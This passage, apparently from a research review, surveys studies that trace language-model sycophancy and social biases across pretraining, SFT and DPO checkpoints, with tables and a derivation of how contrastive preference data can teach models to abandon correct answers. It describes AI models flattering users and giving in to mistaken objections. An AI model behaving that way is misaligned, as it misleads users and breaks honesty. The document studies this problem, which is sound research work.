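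Real patterns are harder to compare because models readily reverse some verdicts without any pressure. Two checkpoints might agree on those questions even if they respond to users differently. Huang and Cai therefore first predict a released model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then add that checkpoint's responses to pressure and calculate how much of the remaining error this removes. The table shows this reduction for moral accounts where the user states an opposing opinion. A negative figure means adding the responses to pressure made the prediction slightly worse.

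| Released model | From its base model | From its own SFT checkpoint | From its own DPO checkpoint | From the best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 3% | 44% | 85% | 19% |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1% | 69% | 98% | 44% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 15% | 46% | 92% | 11% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 9% | 92% | 93% | 14% |

Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model are siblings, meaning assistants built from the same base, in this case Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

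In OLMo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, direct preference optimization (DPO) must have affected agreement on some questions much more than on others, rather than simply amplifying it. If DPO had added about the same amount to the log-odds of agreeing on every question, the SFT checkpoint would predict the released model's pattern of agreement almost as well as the DPO checkpoint does. This holds in OLMo 3 Think, but in the other two models the SFT checkpoint removes only about half as much error as the DPO checkpoint.

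Most base models had little stable pattern of responses to pressure for post-trained models to inherit. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 lineages, knowing how one pretraining checkpoint responded typically reduced the error in predicting the next checkpoint's responses by only 1–13%. Between neighboring post-training checkpoints of OLMo and Tülu 3, the reduction was 65–99%. K2-Horizon's pattern was fairly stable during mid-training but predicted little about the released model.

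Post-training determines much of how a model reacts to pressure, but pretraining indirectly influences which verdicts the released model changes. In the OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B lineages, a pretraining checkpoint's answers without pressure sometimes explained 30–45% of the variation in where the released model yielded.

The pattern also survives better when developers skip SFT. Ai2 trained five versions of OLMo 3 7B with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The base model's responses to pressure removed 33–94% of the remaining error for these versions, averaged over all tested user messages. SFT may overwrite the base model's pattern because it trains the model on a lot of new text, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning only adjusts the answers the model already gives.

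It is less certain that the content of the post-training data determines the pattern. Sibling models differ in their random seeds as well as their data, and nobody has repeated one of these recipes with a new seed to see whether the same questions reappear. In the experiments on status quo bias, three seeds produced scores from −0.53 to 0.27, which suggests that chance could explain some of the difference.

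A model's previous checkpoint is still a useful guide for anyone testing the model before release. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which pressure changed Tülu 3 70B's answers most. The equivalent list for its DPO checkpoint included 90% of those questions, compared with 50% for a sibling's list and 20% expected by chance. None of the questions on the first list were among those on which the model most often changed its answer without pressure, perhaps because pressure can't add much where the model already changes its answer.

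### Three benchmarks in three training pipelines

Yang and colleagues followed three lineages with fewer checkpoints but a wider range of behavior. SycEval measures how often a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one when the user argues for a wrong answer, using mathematics and medical questions. In a 2022 benchmark by Ethan Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their views and then ask a question with two possible answers, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting a questionable premise. All scores in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. "Preference" is the checkpoint after DPO or a similar method.

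| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
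| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these pipelines, although it may have been in others.

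The 92% figure understates the importance of later training because it counts from zero. On the opinion questions, a model with no tendency to agree would score 50. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint scored 29.6 points above that and the final model 43.5, so SFT had produced only about two thirds of the final excess. Of the remaining 13.9 points, 11.7 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards don't obviously favor agreeing with a user's politics or philosophy, so the rise was probably a side effect.

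Base models had the highest scores on SycEval and the lowest on the other two benchmarks, so a single sycophancy score would hide opposite changes. Part of the contrast may be real, since a base model can easily abandon a mathematical answer without being inclined to comfort anyone. But the high SycEval scores are hard to interpret. SycEval has no neutral message for comparison, so a base model that often changes its answer anyway will seem to give in to the user. Half of the rebuttals also came after the model's answer, and for base models those prompts ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which itself suggests a revision. The assistants received the same rebuttals in a chat template without that label.

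The base models' low ELEPHANT scores depend on which replies are counted. Another model judged whether each reply was coherent and addressed the user's situation, and only 15–48% of the base models' replies passed, depending on the model and the dataset. When asked open-ended questions for advice, OLMo 3's base model gave emotional validation in 26% of all replies and 47% of those that passed. After SFT, the rate was 84% with or without the filter, so filtering reduces the apparent effect of SFT from 58 percentage points to 37. Filtering may also favor replies that already resemble an assistant's.

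Even within ELEPHANT, SFT amplified some habits, while another was mostly inherited from pretraining. Emotional validation and indirect advice rose sharply at SFT in all three lineages. The base models already accepted the user's premise in 91–94% of their coherent replies to requests for advice, compared with 63% for human respondents.

SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after a stage of training on reasoning, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would miss this rise and suggest that SFT had reduced sycophancy. However, the intermediate model writes out its reasoning as ordinary text, so its score may not be fully comparable.

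### Scoring training data by an internal direction

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, on 450 of the opinion questions. They recorded it twice for each question, once when the model was given the answer that agreed with the user and once when it was given the other answer. The average difference between the two is a direction in the space of possible activity. If this direction affects sycophancy, adding it to a model's activity while it writes should make the model more sycophantic.

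On 20 new prompts, strong steering of this kind raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3. It barely changed OLMo 3's rating, though steering in the opposite direction lowered it from 27 to 16. The researchers then passed samples of the training data through each finished model and measured how far its activations pointed along the same direction, with zero set at the average training example.

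| Lineage | Average score of SFT data | Average score of preference data | SFT examples seen per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 |

The average scores were similar, but the models saw far more SFT data, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every lineage were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, not causal. A score measures how a finished model responds to a text, not how training on that text changes the model's parameters. A high-scoring example that the model already predicts well would change them very little.

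The direction may also capture more than sycophancy. High-scoring examples tended to describe named people and contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction could partly reflect a cheerful tone. Strong steering made models answer "Agree" on questions where agreeing with the user meant answering "Disagree".

Counting sycophantic examples is a particularly poor guide to the effects of preference training, and could miss the cause of sycophancy completely, because the model learns from the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer. In all three lineages, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so preference training favored the direction even where the average score of its data was unremarkable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found no overt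 examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user in OLMo 3's preference data, but the rate of giving in rose from 12% to 32% when the model was trained on that data.

A causal test would remove the highest-scoring datasets, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of a model retrained after removing the same amount of other data. Even this test could not rule out preference training as a source of the sycophancy, because much of the SFT data came from other companies' assistants, which had been through preference training themselves. SFT may have passed on a habit those assistants learned from human judges.

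### An early representation is not yet a habit

Directions of this kind appear very early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied four traits, including sycophancy, at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Because base models don't follow instructions reliably, the prompts described a character named Alex who had or lacked a trait and asked how Alex would act. A judge discarded replies that were incoherent or didn't express the intended trait. The direction for each trait was the difference in average activity between the remaining replies to the two kinds of prompt.

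Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant made its replies more sycophantic, even though the directions for the four traits were still quite different from their final versions. The results were broadly similar in Apertus, whose first public checkpoint came after 1.4% of its training. Directions could have formed even earlier, since the method cannot find them until a model can write coherent text.

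Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", which is too strong a claim about behavior. A model needs some representation of flattery to write a flattering character, just as it needs one of cruelty to write a villain, even if its own replies are neither flattering nor cruel. The early direction shows that pretraining supplies the representation needed for sycophancy, but post-training can still determine how often and on which questions the assistant is sycophantic.

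This also helps explain a conflict with Gupta and colleagues, who found only a weak trace of sycophancy in base models. They compared questions on which assistants gave in with questions on which the assistants held firm. The resulting directions in four base models had a cosine similarity of only 0.04–0.10 with those in the assistants, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Their directions separate particular questions, while the persona directions separate a sycophantic character from its opposite. A model could represent the character from early in pretraining and learn later which questions to give in on, as the results of Huang and Cai also suggest.

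### Why the measurements conflict

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether base models are sycophantic. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor reduced this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. In Yang and colleagues' later test, base models sided with the user in about 72% of the replies that took a clear position.

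Llama 3.1 8B offers a good way to see why the results differ, because four studies tested the same base model.

| Study | Answer under pressure | Pressure from the user | How the answer was recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Usually none yet | One of seven misleading cues, such as a suggested answer | Probabilities of letters | Switched on 11 pairs of prompts, against about 5,950 for its assistant |
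| Yao and colleagues | Its own correct answer | Doubt without a reason | Probabilities of letters | Gave up at most 20% of exam answers, even among the least firm |
| Huang and Cai | A planted verdict on a factual claim | An opposing opinion | Probabilities of two words | 6 points more reversals than after a neutral remark |
| Yang and colleagues | Its own correct answer | Argued rebuttals, some before the question | Free text, judged by a model | 59% of correct answers became incorrect |

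The first three results suggest a model that is fairly steady, while the fourth suggests one that changes its answers easily. The kind of pressure probably explains a large part of this difference. The rebuttals in the fourth study, some of which included invented reasons and fabricated citations, gave the model more reason to change its answer than bare doubt does. The fourth study also had no neutral condition, so its 59% includes an unknown number of spontaneous changes, which Huang and Cai subtract from their results.

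Tests with planted answers also measure something different from tests with a model's own answers. A model that defends its own correct answer usually has some knowledge to support it. When researchers plant both verdicts, one contradicts what the model would have said, so reversing it may correct a mistake. But testing only correct answers gives each checkpoint a different set of questions, unless researchers choose questions that every model gets right. Those questions are easy, so models are probably less likely to change their answers, which adds another difference between the tests.

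Whether researchers record answers as probabilities or as judged text matters most for base models, and even a readable answer can be uninformative. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, OLMo 3's base model absolved 99.7% of them and SmolLM3's absolved 0.2%. Each model gave almost the same answer to every post, so neither number measures sycophancy.

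These differences also affect finished models. For OLMo 3 7B, Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled the rate at which the model gave up correct answers, while its SycEval score rose by only 3.3 points. SycEval's higher starting point doesn't explain the gap, because DPO multiplied the odds of yielding by about 3.5 on the first test and 1.15 on SycEval. The first test used multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, followed by objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". DPO may have made the model more likely to obey such demands without making it much more likely to yield to arguments.

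Huang and Cai, by contrast, found that OLMo 3 Instruct capitulated less than its base model on moral accounts. Their control may partly explain this. From the DPO stage onward, planting a verdict in this model made it less likely to repeat that verdict, even when the user only asked for a final answer. If a model changes its verdict more often without pressure, pressure can add fewer changes, so measured capitulation can fall even as the model becomes less steady.

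The internal evidence differs again. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding the sycophancy direction to OLMo 3 had less effect after DPO. But they measured how much steering increased sycophancy above the model's normal level, not how sycophantic it was without steering. Results also varied within ELEPHANT, where DPO increased OLMo 3's emotional validation of people who had behaved badly from 74% to 88% but reduced its acceptance of their framing from 88% to 71%. DPO's effect on sycophancy in this model therefore depends on which habit is measured.

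### What counts as pretraining

Saying that a habit comes from pretraining can mean that it appeared before the developer released the base model, or that the model learned it from text people wrote for other purposes. These meanings used to coincide, but they differ when developers add instructions and model-written answers to the later part of pretraining. OLMo 3's tendency to drop a verdict comes from pretraining in the first sense, because the model inherited it from its base model. But it probably acquired much of that tendency from assistant-style data, since the tendency jumped when developers added such data.

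The boundary also depends on how developers name their stages. OLMo 3's mid-training comes before its base release, while SmolLM3's comes after its own. On the opinion questions, SmolLM3's agreement with users rose by about 20 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, mostly during mid-training. If the developers had released their base model one stage later, with the same training, most of that increase would have counted as inherited.

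Using earlier assistants to select or write pretraining data makes the origin of sycophancy harder to trace. Qwen2.5's base model may have learned to defer from such data, but Gupta and colleagues note that comparing checkpoints can't test this. Web pages collected since ChatGPT's release probably also contain chatbot conversations, so even ordinary pretraining would expose a model to earlier assistants' behavior.

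The kind of text that precedes a habit is therefore more informative than the training stage the habit belongs to. In OLMo 3, deference to an opinion in a single message was present before the instruction data, which suggests that it came from ordinary text. The tendency to abandon an earlier verdict grew after the instruction data were added, but Apertus shows that instruction-style text doesn't always have this effect. Researchers could determine whether the instruction data caused the increase in OLMo 3 by repeating its mid-training from the same checkpoint, once with those data and once with an equal amount of other text.

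## Experiments that swap the base model or the training data

To turn a base model into a released assistant, developers choose demonstrations, preference pairs, algorithms and dozens of settings, and they usually run the full training process only once. If the assistant yields to users more often than the base model does, any of these choices could be responsible, and so could chance. Comparing assistants from two companies doesn't isolate the cause, because their base models differ too. Researchers can isolate it by doing the training themselves and changing one factor at a time. They can train two base models on the same examples to test the effect of the base model, or train one base model on two sets of examples to test the effect of the examples.

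Experiments that swap the base model or the training data seem to give conflicting results. Researchers attributed most of the biases found after fine-tuning to the base model in one experiment, and a large rise in capitulation to the preference data in another.

### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

The first of these experiments grew out of *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which compared released models on three biases known from human judgment. In the certainty effect, people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but many switch when the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. In the decoy effect, people become more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse alternative to it is added. Each score is how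 often a model gives a particular answer in a version meant to trigger the bias, minus how often it does so in a neutral version. The table shows scores before and after tuning.

| Bias | GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
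| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Results for the decoy effect were mixed, but the overall conclusion was that tuning introduces biases or amplifies them.

The base models' low scores may be misleading, though. In the decoy test, GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. When the researchers added a few unrelated example choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the Instruct version's score without such examples. The other base models' scores stayed near zero. At least one base model therefore already had the bias but showed it only when the format was clearer.

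The comparison also couldn't show which part of the tuning mattered. Flan-T5 learned from standard language tasks, OpenAI's models probably learned from conversations with an assistant, and Mistral's developers didn't name their instruction data.

### Two base models crossed with two datasets

In a 2025 follow-up, Itzhak and colleagues used a method they call cross-tuning. This experiment produced the widely varying status quo scores described earlier. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each of two instruction datasets: Tulu 2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They used three seeds for each combination and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases.

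They chose these base models because belief bias had moved in opposite directions in the released assistants. On valid arguments, it rose from −0.03 to 0.50 when T5's developers trained it on Flan, but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 between the base OLMo model and its released assistant. A negative score means the model accepted valid arguments less often when the conclusion was believable than when the argument was about made-up objects. If Flan had caused T5's positive score, training OLMo on Flan should produce one too.

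| Base model and data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu 2 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| T5, Flan | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| T5, Tulu 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, so the base model determined the direction of the bias. Neither base model showed the bias before fine-tuning, so by the usual definitions fine-tuning created it, even though the same data produced opposite biases in the two base models. The base models may instead have already had the bias but been unable to express it, since both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU.

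To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a profile and tested whether profiles were more alike among models with the same base or the same dataset. They used the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other. They repeated the analysis with longer profiles that had a separate score for each test scenario.

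| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model worked better. A clustering algorithm that received only the longer profiles also split them by base model, with two exceptions. But a score of 0.104 is low, since a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.25 as no substantial grouping. On the 32 biases, models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base, and for datasets the difference was 4%. Much of the distance between models must come from something else, such as the seed.

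Few of the 32 biases are social. The bandwagon effect, or adopting a belief or action because others have, is the closest to conformity. Another social bias is in-group bias, or favoring members of one's own group. The table lists the scores for the three seeds.

| Base model and data | Bandwagon effect | In-group bias |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu 2 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 |
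| T5, Flan | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 |
| T5, Tulu 2 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 |

The average bandwagon score was 0.10 for OLMo and 0.08 for T5 when grouped by base model, and 0.12 for Tulu 2 and 0.06 for Flan when grouped by fine-tuning data. These differences are small compared with the differences between seeds, which reached 0.29 for the bandwagon effect and 0.75 for in-group bias. The finding that bias profiles follow the base model is therefore weak evidence about where conformity comes from.

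The experiment may also underestimate the influence of the data, because the researchers trained only adapters (small sets of added parameters) and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models trained on Flan had an average belief bias of 0.10 on valid arguments, a fifth of the original Flan-T5's score. As a check, they analyzed six models that other developers had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Tulu 2 or on users' shared ChatGPT conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when they grouped these models by base and 0.014 when they grouped them by dataset. Adapters are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although six models is a small sample. None of the controlled runs included preference optimization.

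### Swaps that include preference data

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did vary the preference data, and they too found that the starting model mattered more than the data. In their politeness test, a friend has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the model chooses among eight replies such as "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight a model gives to being informative and to being kind.

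One study trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, using two algorithms. UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated ratings, made both models more informative than HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments, did. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout, and training on the same data didn't make their profiles converge. The developers had already post-trained both models, so the lasting difference could come from that rather than from pretraining.

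Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer to testing every combination of base model and training data. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two SFT datasets, then trained them on two preference datasets with three algorithms. They measured the models' opinions on 11 topics, such as immigration. After SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions, it rose by only 0.01, and supportive answers became more common instead. These shifts matched the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

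Ordinary preference data changed these opinions much less, although one algorithm still raised support on climate questions by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data, since the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. To test this, they wrote pairs with opposite positions. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support on immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. Reversing the labels moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, which was rare after SFT. The reweighting formula predicts this, because the same reward adds less probability to a rarer answer.

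In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, after applying Gemini's SFT data to a version of the model that had only been pretrained. The team doesn't extend this claim to other models.

### A habit that passes through neutral-looking answers

These results suggest that preference training won't change a habit unless the preferred and rejected answers visibly differ in it. Blank and colleagues found a counterexample, described earlier, in which DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. None of the 11 objections used to measure these rates included an alternative answer.

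Their audit of the preference data found nothing that would obviously teach this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. The preferred answer did not give in to a mistaken user in any of those 11. An AI judge also checked the answers for agreement with anything the user believed. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The dataset's visible content should therefore have made the model less sycophantic.

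The usual explanation, that human judges reward agreement, doesn't apply to much of this data. For about half of the pairs, the developers had Qwen3 32B write one answer and Qwen3 0.6B the other, and labeled the larger model's answer as preferred without anyone judging the two. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 chose among answers from 23 models. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone increased how often the model gave in, to 38%, compared with 21% for the GPT-judged half.

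Human judges have a modest preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) calculated how much more often judges preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the Chatbot Arena website and 1.5 in a dataset from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but Arena voters also favored validation by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral claims.

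Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed only the instructions to an AI judge. Telling it to reward values such as supportiveness, rather than suppress them, raised inappropriate agreement in a small Llama model by about 3 points. They had picked values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, so this is probably near the largest effect such wording has in a short training run.

### Why the ratio between the two writers matters

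Suppose model C writes every preferred answer and model R writes every rejected one. Write C(y) and R(y) for the probability that each gives to an answer y. Someone who sees two unlabeled answers, y₁ and y₂, can use Bayes' rule to work out the odds that C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂:

odds = C(y₁) R(y₂) / (C(y₂) R(y₁))

Taking logarithms gives

log odds = log(C(y₁) / R(y₁)) − log(C(y₂) / R(y₂))

DPO, like the reward models described earlier, treats these log-odds as the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the reward that best fits the labels is log(C(y) / R(y)). An answer earns a high reward if C is much more likely to write it than R is, even if C seldom writes it. Qwen3 32B gave up a correct answer in 13.6% of the tests and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6%, a ratio of about 22. By this logic, the reward that best fits the labels favors giving in.

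The derivation applies only to the kinds of prompt in the training data, and hardly any of those contain an objection. For the habit of giving in to spread, what the student model learns from recipes and coding questions has to carry over to disputes about facts. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so Blank and colleagues tested it by training 15 students on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. The table shows some of the pairs, with each writer's own rate in brackets. Before training, all the students gave in 12.5% of the time.

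| Writer of preferred answers | Writer of rejected answers | Ratio | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 22 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 9 | 36.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 0.8 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

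The first and last rows use the same prompts and answers, but with the labels swapped. (The paper reports 35% for the original labels in its text and 38.1% in its detailed results.) Swapping the labels almost eliminated the habit, but it also taught the student to write like a much weaker model. The student's MMLU score fell from 58% to 39%, partly because its answers became too long for the test.

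A preferred writer's own rate of giving in matters less than the contrast. OLMo 2 7B gave in far more often than Qwen3 14B, but its student gave in about half as often. The student in the first row gave in almost three times as often as the model whose answers it had learned to prefer, so it can't simply have copied that model's rate.

The ratio may not be the only cause. In most pairs, the writer that gave in more was also the more capable one, so students could be learning something else that comes with capability. The two OLMo 2 rows are evidence against this, because in them the smaller model gave in more and preferring its answers raised the student's rate. But Qwen3 14B gave in slightly less than Qwen3 4B, and preferring its answers still doubled the student's rate.

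SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO on the same dataset. Six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised it to between 32% and 45%. SFT moves a model toward the writer of the preferred answers, while contrastive methods push it further in whatever direction that writer differs from the writer of the rejected answers, and can push it past both.

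The researchers couldn't find a small group of examples responsible for the effect. The model gave in just as often after they removed the 60,000 examples that a data-attribution method ranked as most responsible. The same method had greatly reduced a different unwanted behavior in earlier work. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the Qwen half barely changed the rate, while training on 75,000 matched the effect of the full dataset. The effect apparently comes from a slight difference between the writers that is spread over most of the answers. The Google DeepMind team also found that filtering SFT data for unwanted traits often works poorly.

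### The starting model and the data in one comparison

In Tülu 3, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Its developers used a GPT model to choose among answers from many models, so the preferred and rejected answers probably didn't differ as consistently in which model wrote them. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and SFT checkpoint but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. DPO then raised the rate to 27.0%. Only the answers and their labels had changed, so the preference data must have caused the difference.

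They also trained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data, so two starting models can be compared after DPO on the same data. The next table includes a second set of objections, which named a wrong answer.

| Objection | Starting model | After SFT | After DPO on OLMo 3's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative named | OLMo 3 7B | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| No alternative named | Tülu 3 8B | 11.4% | 28.6% |
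| Wrong answer named | OLMo 3 7B | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Wrong answer named | Tülu 3 8B | 71.4% | 60.8% |

When the user objected without naming an alternative, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 started at similar rates and rose by similar amounts. When the user named a wrong answer, the two models' rates were far apart at the start and remained so. A researcher who tested only the first kind of objection would therefore attribute the result to the preference data, while one who tested only the second would attribute it to the starting model. OLMo 3's rate for named answers was already too high to rise much, but Tülu 3's had room to rise and fell instead.

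The apparent conflict with Itzhak and colleagues has a similar explanation. They varied the base model and the SFT data, did no preference training, and measured mostly non-social biases, such as errors of logic. In their main experiments, Blank and colleagues varied the preference data for a single SFT checkpoint, and therefore a single base model, and measured one social habit. Neither set of experiments could have found an effect of a factor that was held fixed or left out, so each group's claim about the main cause applies only to the factors it varied.

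The size of an effect also depends on how different the alternatives are. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B differ greatly in how often they give in, and a more similar pair would have made preference data seem to have a smaller effect. The mild contrasts in the data used by Bhatia and colleagues likewise made the effect of preference data look weak.

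The base model and the training data are not fully separate either. Preference data written by Qwen models can pass on habits from Qwen's own pretraining and post-training. Reward models are also built on base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama favor words about agency, while those built on Gemma favor words about communion (connection with others). The Llama and Gemma base models show the same biases. A developer who used one of these reward models to train a different assistant could therefore transfer a pretraining bias from one model family to another.

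### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the base model, the SFT data and the preference data in all combinations and then tests the resulting models on conformity, default acceptance and repeated games. The smallest such experiment would use two versions of each ingredient, giving eight combinations, and train each combination with three seeds. All 24 models would help estimate the effect of each ingredient. For the SFT data, for example, researchers would compare the average result of the 12 models trained on one dataset with that of the other 12.

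Three seeds per combination would be enough for some habits but not all. If the standard deviation between seeds were about 0.15, as it was for the most variable bandwagon scores, the standard error of each comparison would be about 0.06. If it were 0.44, as it was for status quo bias in OLMo, the standard error would be 0.18, and the experiment could detect only a very large effect.

The base models should be fully open and similar in size, such as OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. For the preference data, two pairs of writers would answer the same prompts. In one pair, the writer of the preferred answers would conform more than the other writer, and in the second pair it would conform less. The writers in each pair should be about equally capable, so that a change in the student's conformity can't come from learning to write better or worse. The researchers would also measure how readily each writer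 accepts defaults and how readily it retaliates. If the ratio rule is right, a pair whose writers differ in conformity but retaliate equally often should change only the student's conformity.

Parts of these tests already exist. To test conformity, researchers would show the model a majority that gives a wrong answer, with a control in which the prompt repeats that answer without attributing it to anyone. The tests for defaults and games could be those proposed earlier. In the default test, the model chooses a number after the prompt either preselects one or merely mentions it, and in the game test, it chooses its next move after a scripted round. Researchers would run all the tests on the base models and again after SFT and after preference training.

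The eight combinations would also show whether the ingredients interact. Preference data might raise conformity only where SFT has left the model without a strong tendency either way, in which case each dataset's effect would depend on the other. Blank and colleagues trained more than two dozen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so training 24 is realistic, although each would also need its own SFT run. This design would still swap whole base models, so it couldn't separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the architecture or the training settings. To do that, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues ruled out as too expensive.

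## Attempts to change social heuristics

A habit's source doesn't determine where a developer can change it, so removing an inherited habit doesn't necessarily require changing the pretraining text, or removing a created one changing post-training. Yang and colleagues rely partly on the source of sycophancy when they propose a remedy. Because models were already about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as when finished, they recommend better data selection from pretraining onward, and they suggest that developers' choices of data may be more to blame than users' preferences. They may well be right that changing the preference stage alone is not enough.

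### Source and remedy

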